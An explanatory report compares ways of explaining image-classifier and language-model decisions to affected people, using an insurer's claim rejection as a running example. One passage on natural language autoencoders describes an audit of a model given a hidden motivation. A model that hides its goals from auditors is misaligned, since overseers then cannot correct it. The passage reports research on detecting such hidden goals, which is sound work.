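# Explaining the decisions of opaque learned models to the people they affect: image classifiers and language systems compared

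## Why is a learned model's decision hard to explain to the person it affects?

Explainability research studies how to explain to people why a computer model produced a particular output. This matters most when the output decides something for a person. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use models to sort applications and claims. *How the machine thinks*, an article on the opacity of such systems, lists credit scoring, fraud detection and qualification for loans and insurance among their uses. Many of these systems are learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules that someone wrote. In this report, the operator is the organisation that uses such a model, and the affected person is the person about whom it makes a decision.

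Suppose an insurer uses two learned models to assess motor claims. One processes a photograph of the damaged car, and the other processes the claimant's written statement of about 200 words. A claimant submits both, both models' outputs favor rejection, and the insurer rejects the claim.

Each model is a classifier, which assigns every case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "pay" and "reject", by computing a score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the insurer rejects at 0.5 or above; the photograph gets 0.62 and the statement 0.55. The points at which the decision switches from one class to the other form the decision boundary. If a model had only two inputs, such as the age of the car and the size of the claim, anyone could draw that boundary as a line on paper. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million inputs, three colour values for each pixel, and nobody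 can draw a boundary in that many dimensions.

If the insurer explains the rejection, the explanation will probably be post-hoc, meaning it is produced after the decision, for a model that nobody built to be readable. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drove the decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. The two are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to generate new ones. Its text will sound right, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the decision. Suppose the insurer blames a gap in the claimant's account of the evening, when the score actually rose because of a stock phrase common in past fraudulent claims. The claimant would spend the whole appeal on the gap. The same paper warns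 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In this case, an explanation that sounded odd would at least have led the claimant to question it.

### What the claimant wants, and what a developer wants

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law, distinguishes three purposes an explanation can serve for the affected person: understanding the decision, contesting it, and altering it. To understand the decision, the claimant needs to know what in the photograph or the statement counted against the claim. To contest it, the claimant needs an error they can demonstrate, such as a reflection on the door that the model scored as old damage. To alter it, the claimant needs a change they can feasibly make, perhaps submitting a second photograph or a repair invoice.

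A single explanation might not do all of this. A claimant who is told "A photograph from the other side would have passed" knows what to do next and has fair grounds for complaint, but still has little idea why the side should matter.

A developer debugging a model needs something different from an explanation than the person affected by its decision does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how researchers found that their network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. This discovery is useful to a developer because it exposes a fault that runs through the whole dataset, and retraining may fix it. A developer can also tolerate an explanation method that is often wrong about single cases, as long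 as it finds real faults often enough. The affected person has only one case and usually no access to the model. Rudin points out that if a simplified stand-in agrees with the original model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the affected person cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

### Where the opacity comes from

A conventional claims program contains lines such as "if the policy had lapsed on the date of the accident, reject". That line is the reason for the decision, and a clerk can copy it into a letter. A learned model instead has numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's scores on past claims come closer to the recorded outcomes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that people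 specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. A weight need not correspond to anything a claims handler would recognise. An engineer at the insurer could print the exact value of every weight in the photograph model, but the claimant could not use the printout to understand the decision.

A neural network's larger parts are also often hard to interpret. The network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number. Researchers have found some neurons that respond to a single recognizable concept, as a neuron for rust or broken glass would. But neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the model representing more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept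 its own. A neuron active on the claimant's statement might respond to rain, legal phrasing and lists of dates, and its activity alone would not reveal which of them mattered. Barez and colleagues add that some of a network's concepts may have no name in any human vocabulary.

There has been a little progress. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. But choosing between "is" and "are" is much simpler than judging a claim, and identifying the neurons behind a decision would still not give the person affected a reason they could understand.

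Interactions between inputs can make a decision hard to explain even when every input is readable. Suppose the photograph model gives a plain picture of a dent a score of 0.2. Rust beside the dent raises the score to 0.3, and so does darkness, but rust and darkness together raise it to 0.8. Each adds 0.1 on its own, and the remaining 0.4 comes from the combination. "We rejected the claim because of the rust" is true in the sense that the claim would have passed without the rust, but the same is true of the darkness. Any explanation that gives each part of the input a single number for its influence (a feature attribution) has to divide the 0.4 between them by some convention. The insurer could instead send the claimant a table of all four scores, but with thirty yes-or-no features that table would have more than a billion rows.

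In language models, the parts combine along several routes at once. When Lindsey and colleagues examined how a model names the sport Michael Jordan plays, they found that both a route specific to Jordan and a general route triggered by the word "sport" supported "basketball". They report such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. A one-sentence explanation of such an output leaves out most of these routes.

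### Equally accurate models, different reasons

The insurer could also have ended up with a different model. For most datasets, many models have nearly the same accuracy, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. These models differ because of ordinary development choices, among which *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) lists the dataset, the features, the type of model and its settings, and even the random seed used to start training.

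Models in the set can disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures it by ambiguity, the share of held-out cases on which the models disagree. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found that disagreement is greatest near decision boundaries and affects people from minority groups more. The same paper adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the situation of an applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept.

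The claimant's statement, at 0.55, is close to the boundary. The insurer could find out how much the result depends on chance by training many models by the same procedure on different samples of equal size and checking how stable the prediction for this claimant is. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) builds on this measure, called self-consistency, for predictions of reoffending. If 40 out of 100 retrained models would have led to payment, then "the model found signs of fraud" is an accurate description of the insurer's model but gives the claimant very little information about the claim.

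The difficulty remains even when models agree on the outcome, because they may reach it for different reasons. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that models in a Rashomon set often produce conflicting feature attributions. Two insurers with equally good models might both reject the photograph, one because of the rust and the other because of the camera angle. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* calls this decision-basis multiplicity, but cautions that differing attributions are evidence of differing mechanisms, not proof. If the effect is real, even a perfectly faithful explanation would be true of one model, and nothing about the car would make it the only correct explanation.

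### Secrecy, and what nobody knows

An operator can also keep an understandable model secret. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that are only proprietary. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed COMPAS, so it is not a learned model, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. The score uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake, and a defendant cannot work out how the mistake affected the score.

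Operators defend secrecy as a way to protect trade secrets and prevent gaming. On gaming, Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be safe to publish, because people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit score. This argument works better for credit than for fraud. An insurer that published exactly which marks on a photograph raise the score would help people stage photographs, so it has a legitimate reason for some secrecy. That secrecy is still the insurer's choice rather than a limit of the technology.

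*How the machine thinks* treats technical illiteracy as a source of opacity separate from secrecy and from the character and scale of the learning algorithms. Most claimants would understand no more if the insurer published the model's weights and code. For the rejected claim, the insurer can state the score and the threshold, what data went into the model, what kind of past claims it learned from, how often it errs, and whether an employee looked at the file. Leaving any of this out of the letter is a choice. But no one at the insurer can say which consideration, of the kind a human claims handler would give, decided the outcome, because the weights hold nothing in that form.

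Other facts are unknown only because nobody has run the test. An operator could find out whether a second photograph would have passed, or how many equally accurate models would have approved payment, using computing time and some staff time. An operator that answers such questions with "the algorithm is too complex" is describing its choice not to run the test as a technical limit.

### Models built to be readable

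Rudin proposes building models that need no separate explanation, rather than explaining black boxes. She starts by arguing that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, the operator could discard the model and use the explanation.

A simpler model fitted to an opaque one can reproduce its outputs but give a false picture of how it produced them. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, it fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simpler model can use race to approximate a score that never takes race as an input. ProPublica's model therefore couldn't establish whether COMPAS used race, which is a separate question from whether COMPAS was fair.

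The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well. Rudin denies that this is generally so for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of previous claims. Her best-known exhibit is a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The whole of it fits in a sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise predict none. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

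share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The three-rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the same data.

That comparison is weaker evidence about learned models than it looks, because COMPAS is not a learned model and may simply predict poorly. More direct evidence comes from a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, the American credit-score company, in which entrants were told to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable models and explained black boxes on those data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results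 and correcting the data.

Rudin also argues that readable models should often exist, because of the same multiplicity that troubles the claimant. If a great many models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Finding it may take heavy computation and expert labour, which Rudin thinks is justified when the decision is serious.

So an insurer that decides from policy age, claim amount and claims history has little excuse for using an opaque model. One is easier to justify for photographs. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition and that sparsity, the use of few inputs, makes no sense for pixels. She proposes a prototype network, which learns typical parts of each class from training images and classifies a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to them. It classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because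 the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. These similarities are the actual computation rather than an explanation added afterwards, and the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity. The claimant would see that a patch of the door matched a stored picture of old rust, but not why the network rated the two as alike.

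Replacing the opaque model with a readable one is even harder for the written statement. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but argues that her remedy, using a readable model instead, is no longer available in many fields because of large language models, the general text systems behind chatbots: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes that a Bayesian network make the decision instead of the language model. Experts draw up this network in advance as a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. In Leonelli's worked scenario on eligibility for benefits, the variables include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. The language model reads the applicant's text and proposes a value for each variable, and the Bayesian network computes the outcome. If the values are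 inconsistent, the language model reads the text again. An applicant could then dispute a particular variable or link.

Leonelli identifies the step that converts sentences into variables as the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model interpreted "the other driver had stopped" as the opposite, the Bayesian network's reasoning would be visible but would start from a false premise. The claimant could still see that premise and correct it, which a score of 0.55 alone would not allow.

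### Reading the network from the inside

The other alternative to post-hoc explanation is to keep the opaque model and try to find out what it computes. This field, mechanistic interpretability, began largely with image networks, where researchers found early layers that detect edges and deeper layers that respond to more complex patterns. Most recent work is on language models.

Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, developed one of the most detailed methods for explaining a single output. They build a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features", many of which a person can label by looking at the texts that activate them. For one prompt, they then draw an attribution graph of the features that led to the output, prune it and group related features by hand. To test the graph, they suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether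 the output changes as the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento.

An intermediate step confirmed by experiment is what the claimant would want. But the researchers found satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they explained only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A trained reader needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to validate it.

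Automating the grouping step reduces the labour. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the grouping to a language model and recovered the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. They could check those results because the correct middle step was known beforehand, which is not the case when a model rejects someone's claim.

Such methods often capture only part of a decision. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit, the part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. If a statement scored 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5, the unexplained part could have decided the outcome. Barez and colleagues also note that most methods trace a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word. This limitation matters little if the model's whole output is "reject",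 but a great deal if the model writes a page of reasoning first.

The measures used to evaluate circuits are also in doubt. Researchers commonly judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the full model's output when they overwrite everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared that score with how well circuits of equal size performed on new cases. In one pool of candidate circuits, the score misranked 24.4% of pairs when researchers overwrote with values from other inputs, and 46.2% when they used averages.

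A newer approach, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses two models to put a network's internal activity into words. One translates activations, the numbers inside the network at a given moment, into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards a close reconstruction. In a test, researchers gave a model a hidden motivation and asked an auditor to uncover it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

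However, the sentences can be false. They sometimes mention details that were not in the input, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such errors does not fall with training. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the output for recurring themes rather than single claims, but an affected person needs a specific claim about their own case. Related tools, called activation oracles, also lack any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of adding one, using models with a secret word trained into them. The most accurate method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each. An insurer could list suspected reasons in the same way, but this would not reveal a reason missing from the list.

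Some of a model's internal activity may be readable but have little to do with its decision. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a set of internal patterns, each tied to a word that the model is disposed to produce. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies them by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change in the activations affects present and later output. These patterns take part in the model's reasoning. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" is active, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

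Yet these patterns make up less than a tenth of the internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model's multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sorting a short statement into "pay" or "reject" looks more like classifying sentiment than like multi-step reasoning, so the readable words may play little part in it. This is an inference from similar tasks, and the words could well matter more for a claim that requires reconciling dates and amounts. For now, an insurer that has to explain a decision to a claimant must rely mostly on changing the photograph or the statement and running the model again.

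## How does probing explain an image classifier's decision?

Boundary probing means changing an input and re-running the model to learn which changes alter or reverse its decision. The photograph of the damaged car scored 0.62, above the rejection threshold of 0.5. Anyone with permission to run the model can cover one part of the picture at a time and check whether the score falls, which produces a map of the regions that counted against the claim. They can also search for a similar picture that passes, but this is harder to do well because the nearest one usually looks exactly like the picture that failed.

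Image networks commonly shrink a photograph before processing it. Suppose the insurer's network works on 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values.

### Covering parts of the photograph

The simplest probe is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over test images and recorded the network's output at every position. For the car, the insurer could divide the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of cells, each 16 pixels wide. An engineer covers one cell at a time with grey, runs the model and records how far the score falls from its value on the untouched picture. This takes 196 runs, plus one on the untouched picture. If the score drops from 0.62 to 0.41 when grey covers a patch of rust on the door, that cell gets 0.21, and the claim would have passed with the patch hidden.

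One of Zeiler and Fergus's test images showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In another image, of a car, the most active feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. Looking only at the most active feature would therefore have identified the wrong region.

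Covering one cell at a time fails when the picture contains the same evidence twice. If the door has two patches of rust and either is enough for a rejection, hiding one doesn't change the score, so the map shows no effect for either.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) avoids this by hiding many parts at once in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it for any classifier that can return a score (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). It would work as follows on the car photograph.

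1. A segmentation algorithm divides the picture into about 50 superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels: a headlight, a strip of bumper, the rust.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies and greys out a random set of superpixels in each. A list of 50 ones and zeros, written z′, records which superpixels are still visible.
3. The insurer's model scores every copy.
4. Each copy z gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original picture and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that still resemble the photograph count for more.
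5. The program fits a linear formula g(z′), which adds up one number per visible superpixel, so as to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the model's score for the copy and the sum runs over all 1,000 copies.

The fitted numbers are the explanation. A superpixel with +0.15 pushed the score towards rejection, and one with −0.03 towards payment. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a few nonzero numbers, ten in their image examples. The 50 segments and 1,000 copies are their software's default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). In 2016, one explanation for Google's Inception network took about ten minutes to produce.

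Inception's top label for a picture of a dog and an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", with probability 0.32, followed by "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. LIME's map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable.

A map can also show that a classifier relied on something unrelated to the object. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled almost any animal in front of snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's maps, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. A claimant whose map highlighted the wet road instead of the door could raise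 a similar problem in an appeal.

LIME can assign influence only to things that a superpixel can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where no combination of visible and hidden patches isolates the tone. LIME would also miss poor light across the whole car photograph. The division into patches matters too, because the regression runs on the ones and zeros, not the pixels, so everything inside one patch shares a single number. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this division for images of documents, such as the scanned repair invoices an insurer might classify.

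A car with a flat grey patch over the rust on its door is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike the pictures in the training data, so the network's response to it may not show how it classifies ordinary cars. The grey patch itself could change the score, even if the rust had no effect. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* therefore replaces the grey with content that a second network generates to match the surroundings.

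### Dividing the credit

A formula that adds separate contributions also fits badly when parts act together. In the earlier example, a plain dent scored 0.2, rust or darkness alone raised it to 0.3, and the two together raised it to 0.8. A least-squares fit to those four scores, all weighted equally, gives rust and darkness 0.3 each but puts the actual picture at 0.7 and the plain dent at 0.1, each 0.1 too low.

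Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP that rules out such errors for the picture in question. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide a joint payoff among players. For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction makes the sum an average over all orders in which the features could be revealed one by one. Rust adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed after darkness, so its value is the average, 0.3. Darkness also gets 0.3. Added to the starting score of 0.2, the two values now give 0.8.

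The 0.4 that came from the combination is split equally between the two. This is a convention, but Lundberg and Lee give a reason for preferring it. They require that the contributions add up to the model's actual score, that a feature absent from the input gets zero, and that a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the score in every combination as it did before. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so LIME can violate the first or third condition.

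The theorem assumes a list of features and a definition of "absent", and the engineer has to choose both. Splitting the door into two superpixels instead of one may change the numbers. Strictly, f(S) is the model's average score over all the plausible appearances of the hidden parts, given the visible ones. In practice, programs often assume that the parts are independent, which is false for adjacent pieces of a car door.

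Exact values are also far too expensive. Fifty superpixels have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, and at a thousand runs a second the insurer would need more than 35,000 years. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression can estimate the same values if the copies get different weights:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, v) × v × (M − v) ]

Here v is the number of visible superpixels, and C(M, v) is the number of ways to choose them. With M = 50, a copy that shows only one superpixel, or all but one, gets a weight of 0.02, while a copy that shows 25 gets less than 10⁻¹⁵. LIME gives little weight to a copy that is almost entirely grey, but this scheme gives it one of the highest weights because it shows what one superpixel contributes on its own.

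### Very small changes

Instead of hiding a region, an engineer can ask how the score would respond to a tiny change in a single colour value. Doing this by trial would take one run for each of the 150,528 values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get all the answers from one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. They approximate the score S near the original image I₀ by a linear formula:

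S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each colour value, and b is a constant. Taking the largest absolute rate among each pixel's three colours gives one number per pixel, and these numbers form a picture called a saliency map or gradient map. Its bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most.

Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with a network that had learned only from labels such as "dog". Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which trained on marked positions. So the gradient tends to concentrate on the object.

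A gradient map requires access to the network's weights, which the insurer has and the claimant does not. Unlike occlusion, it measures only the effect of very small changes to the image. The map for the car shows how the score would change if the rust were very slightly redder or paler, but the score might change quite differently if the rust were gone.

All of these methods show where the evidence is in an image, but not what would have counted as better evidence. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat picture. The heat maps for "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat" both highlight the area around the face, so comparing them does not reveal why the network chose one breed over the other. An altered picture that gives the same cat longer, fluffier fur makes the reason visible.

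### Searching for a picture that passes

A counterfactual explanation states a changed input for which the decision would have been different. The standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, concerns a loan: the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have lent at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who wrote that paper, turn the search for such a statement into a calculation:

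min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

For the car, x is the original photograph as a list of 150,528 numbers, and x′ is a candidate replacement. The function f_w gives the model's score, where w stands for the model's weights. The target y′ is the score the insurer is looking for, say 0.49. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the original, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes missing the target. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights while the pictures stay fixed, this search adjusts only the picture.

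While λ is small, the best solution is to leave the photograph unchanged. The program solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to 0.49. In effect, it looks for the image closest to the original that changes the decision. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other decision on the changed input, and minimal if no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Checking validity takes one run of the model, but minimality is harder to establish because the search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. They also suggest offering the others as alternative explanations.

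The choice of distance decides what kind of answer comes out. They recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. A change then counts as large only relative to normal variation, and the sum of absolute differences favours changing a few features over changing all of them slightly.

In their experiments with a model that predicts law students' grades, a search using plain squared distance produced an undergraduate grade average of −1.6 for one student. In other cases it set race, recorded as 0 or 1, to a fraction such as 0.3. Rescaling each feature by its usual spread brought the grade averages back to a sensible range. The fractions disappeared only when the researchers ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result.

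### Why the smallest change is invisible

Anyone can see that a grade average of −1.6 is impossible, but the same kind of failure is invisible in a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If there are n input values and the weights have average absolute size m, shifting every value by a small amount ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the score by ε × m × n.

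For the insurer's network n is 150,528. Suppose m is 0.01. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible shift is 1/255 of the range, and

1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

To compare this with the claim, suppose the network converts its linear score to a number between 0 and 1 with the usual logistic function. The photograph's 0.62 then corresponds to a linear score of about 0.49, and the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to zero. Reversing the decision therefore requires lowering the linear score by about 0.49, and the search can lower it by up to 5.9. Changing roughly one colour value in twelve by a single step would be enough. Changing all of them by one step would take the final score from 0.62 to about 0.004, and no one could see the difference in the photograph.

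Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its upward and downward effects cancel. If all the weights were about 0.01 in size, the noise would typically move the linear score by 0.015. The harm comes from a shift that lines up with the weights, which a search for the smallest sufficient change can find. The arithmetic therefore does not imply that a speck of dust on the lens would decide a claim.

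Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not linear, behave nearly linearly because designers choose components that are easy to train. In one demonstration, they shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an image file can hold, and changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In another demonstration, they altered handwritten 3s and 7s by a larger amount, and the error rate of a simple linear classifier rose from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern they added did not recognisably relate to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

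An adversarial example satisfies the formula, and Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name". It is valid, may well be minimal, and accurately reflects the model, since the insurer's network really would have approved the altered picture. But the claimant would receive two photographs that look identical and be told that one passed and the other failed. This would not show that the decision was close, because much clearer rejections could be reversed in the same way.

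Wachter and colleagues suggest that these pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual must therefore be close to the original and also come from a "possible world". In 2017 they thought that methods for finding such counterfactuals for photographs needed more research.

Training the classifier to resist adversarial examples would help somewhat. When Goodfellow and colleagues included such examples in training, one network's error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became easier to interpret. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that resistant classifiers give more meaningful counterfactuals but are often much less accurate. The claimant could also object that a retrained classifier is a different model from the one that rejected the claim.

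### Restricting the search to realistic pictures

Most recent methods leave the classifier unchanged and add a generative model, a second network that has learned what real pictures look like. This is usually a diffusion model, which is trained to remove random noise that has been added to real images. To produce a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the photograph, and the diffusion model removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the other decision. This tends to remove imperceptible patterns, because the diffusion model replaces them with features typical of pictures of cars.

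Steering the program is awkward because the classifier learned from clean pictures, but the program is working on a noisy one. DiME, an early method, estimates a clean picture at every stage. Oueslati and colleagues report that this takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs at most 15 rounds. On the car photograph, *FiRe* would work as follows.

1. Mix the photograph with random noise, 60% picture to 40% noise. Keep this noise level throughout.
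2. Compute a gradient map for "pay" on the current clean picture, averaged over 20 slightly disturbed copies. Select the strongest pixels (5% to 20% of the picture, depending on the task), keep the largest connected region and widen it a little. Suppose this region covers the rust on the door.
3. Compute a penalty that is high if the classifier still favours rejection or if the clean picture has drifted from the original. Move the noisy picture in the direction that reduces the penalty, but only inside the regions selected so far. Everything else goes back to its starting state.
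4. Have the generator predict a clean picture from the noisy one in a single pass. Paste the selected region into the original photograph with soft edges.
5. Run the classifier on the result. Stop if the probability of "pay" has reached 0.85; otherwise return to step 2.

The push in step 3 gets stronger with each round and weaker as the probability nears 0.85. More than 99% of the successful searches finished within ten rounds.

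Zeng and colleagues also tested the method without some of these parts, on a task that adds or removes a smile in celebrity portraits. A single push reversed the classifier's decision for 41.6% of images. Fifteen pushes along the usual path of decreasing noise reversed 90.3%, but the changes spread into the hair and the background. Holding the noise level constant raised the figure to 95.2%, and adding the region selection raised it to 99.9%.

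The result is not strictly minimal, because the search continues until the rejection score is 0.15, although the claim would have passed at a score just under 0.5. Part of the visible repair to the door might therefore have been unnecessary. The insurer could stop the search at a score closer to 0.5, but the change might then be too slight for the claimant to see.

### Four recent designs

Luu and colleagues also confine the edit to one region, but they choose the region with a heat map for the original label and edit it with Stable Diffusion, a general image generator. The generator works in a latent space, a compressed description of the image. Their program first adjusts the generator to reproduce the background faithfully. It then alternates between removing noise and following the classifier's gradient, which it sets to zero outside the region. They prove that this pruned gradient always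 lies within 90 degrees of the full one, so a small enough step still moves the picture towards the target class.

In one example, the method added black stripes and spots to a cougar cub until the classifier labelled it a cheetah, and left the grass and rocks unchanged. Each image took about 150 seconds. Someone has to hand-tune the heat-map threshold that determines how large an area the method can change. On 100 test images, the method reversed every decision with a moderate threshold and 95% with a stricter one, which left a smaller area to change.

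Stable Diffusion also receives the name of the target class as text. It has learned separately what a cheetah looks like, so some of the spots may come from that rather than from anything the classifier relies on. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Looking in the Mirror* against methods with separate encoders and generators in general. Their own method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the classifier's internal features. In the last layer of a typical image network, the score is a linear function of these features, so the decision boundary between two classes is flat, like a mirror. Mirror-CFE computes the photograph's position in this feature space, draws the shortest line to the boundary and continues the same distance beyond it.

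For the car, the line starts at a rejection score of 0.62, crosses the decision boundary at 0.5 and ends at the reflected point, which scores 0.38. A generator trained for this classifier draws a picture for any point on the line, so the claimant could watch the door change gradually and see what it looks like when the decision flips. Of the four methods, this one therefore shows the boundary most directly.

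The method of Chowdhury and colleagues can still produce changes that people cannot see. They test for such changes by blurring each counterfactual, which should destroy a fine adversarial pattern, and running the classifier again. On handwritten digits, 99% of their counterfactuals survived the blur, compared with 79% for the best competing method. However, they acknowledge that the first picture past the boundary was still adversarial in several of their examples with clothing and blood cells. About 99% of the first pictures in those datasets survived the blur, so surviving it does not guarantee a visible change. The changes became visible further along the line, where the pictures also differed more from the original.

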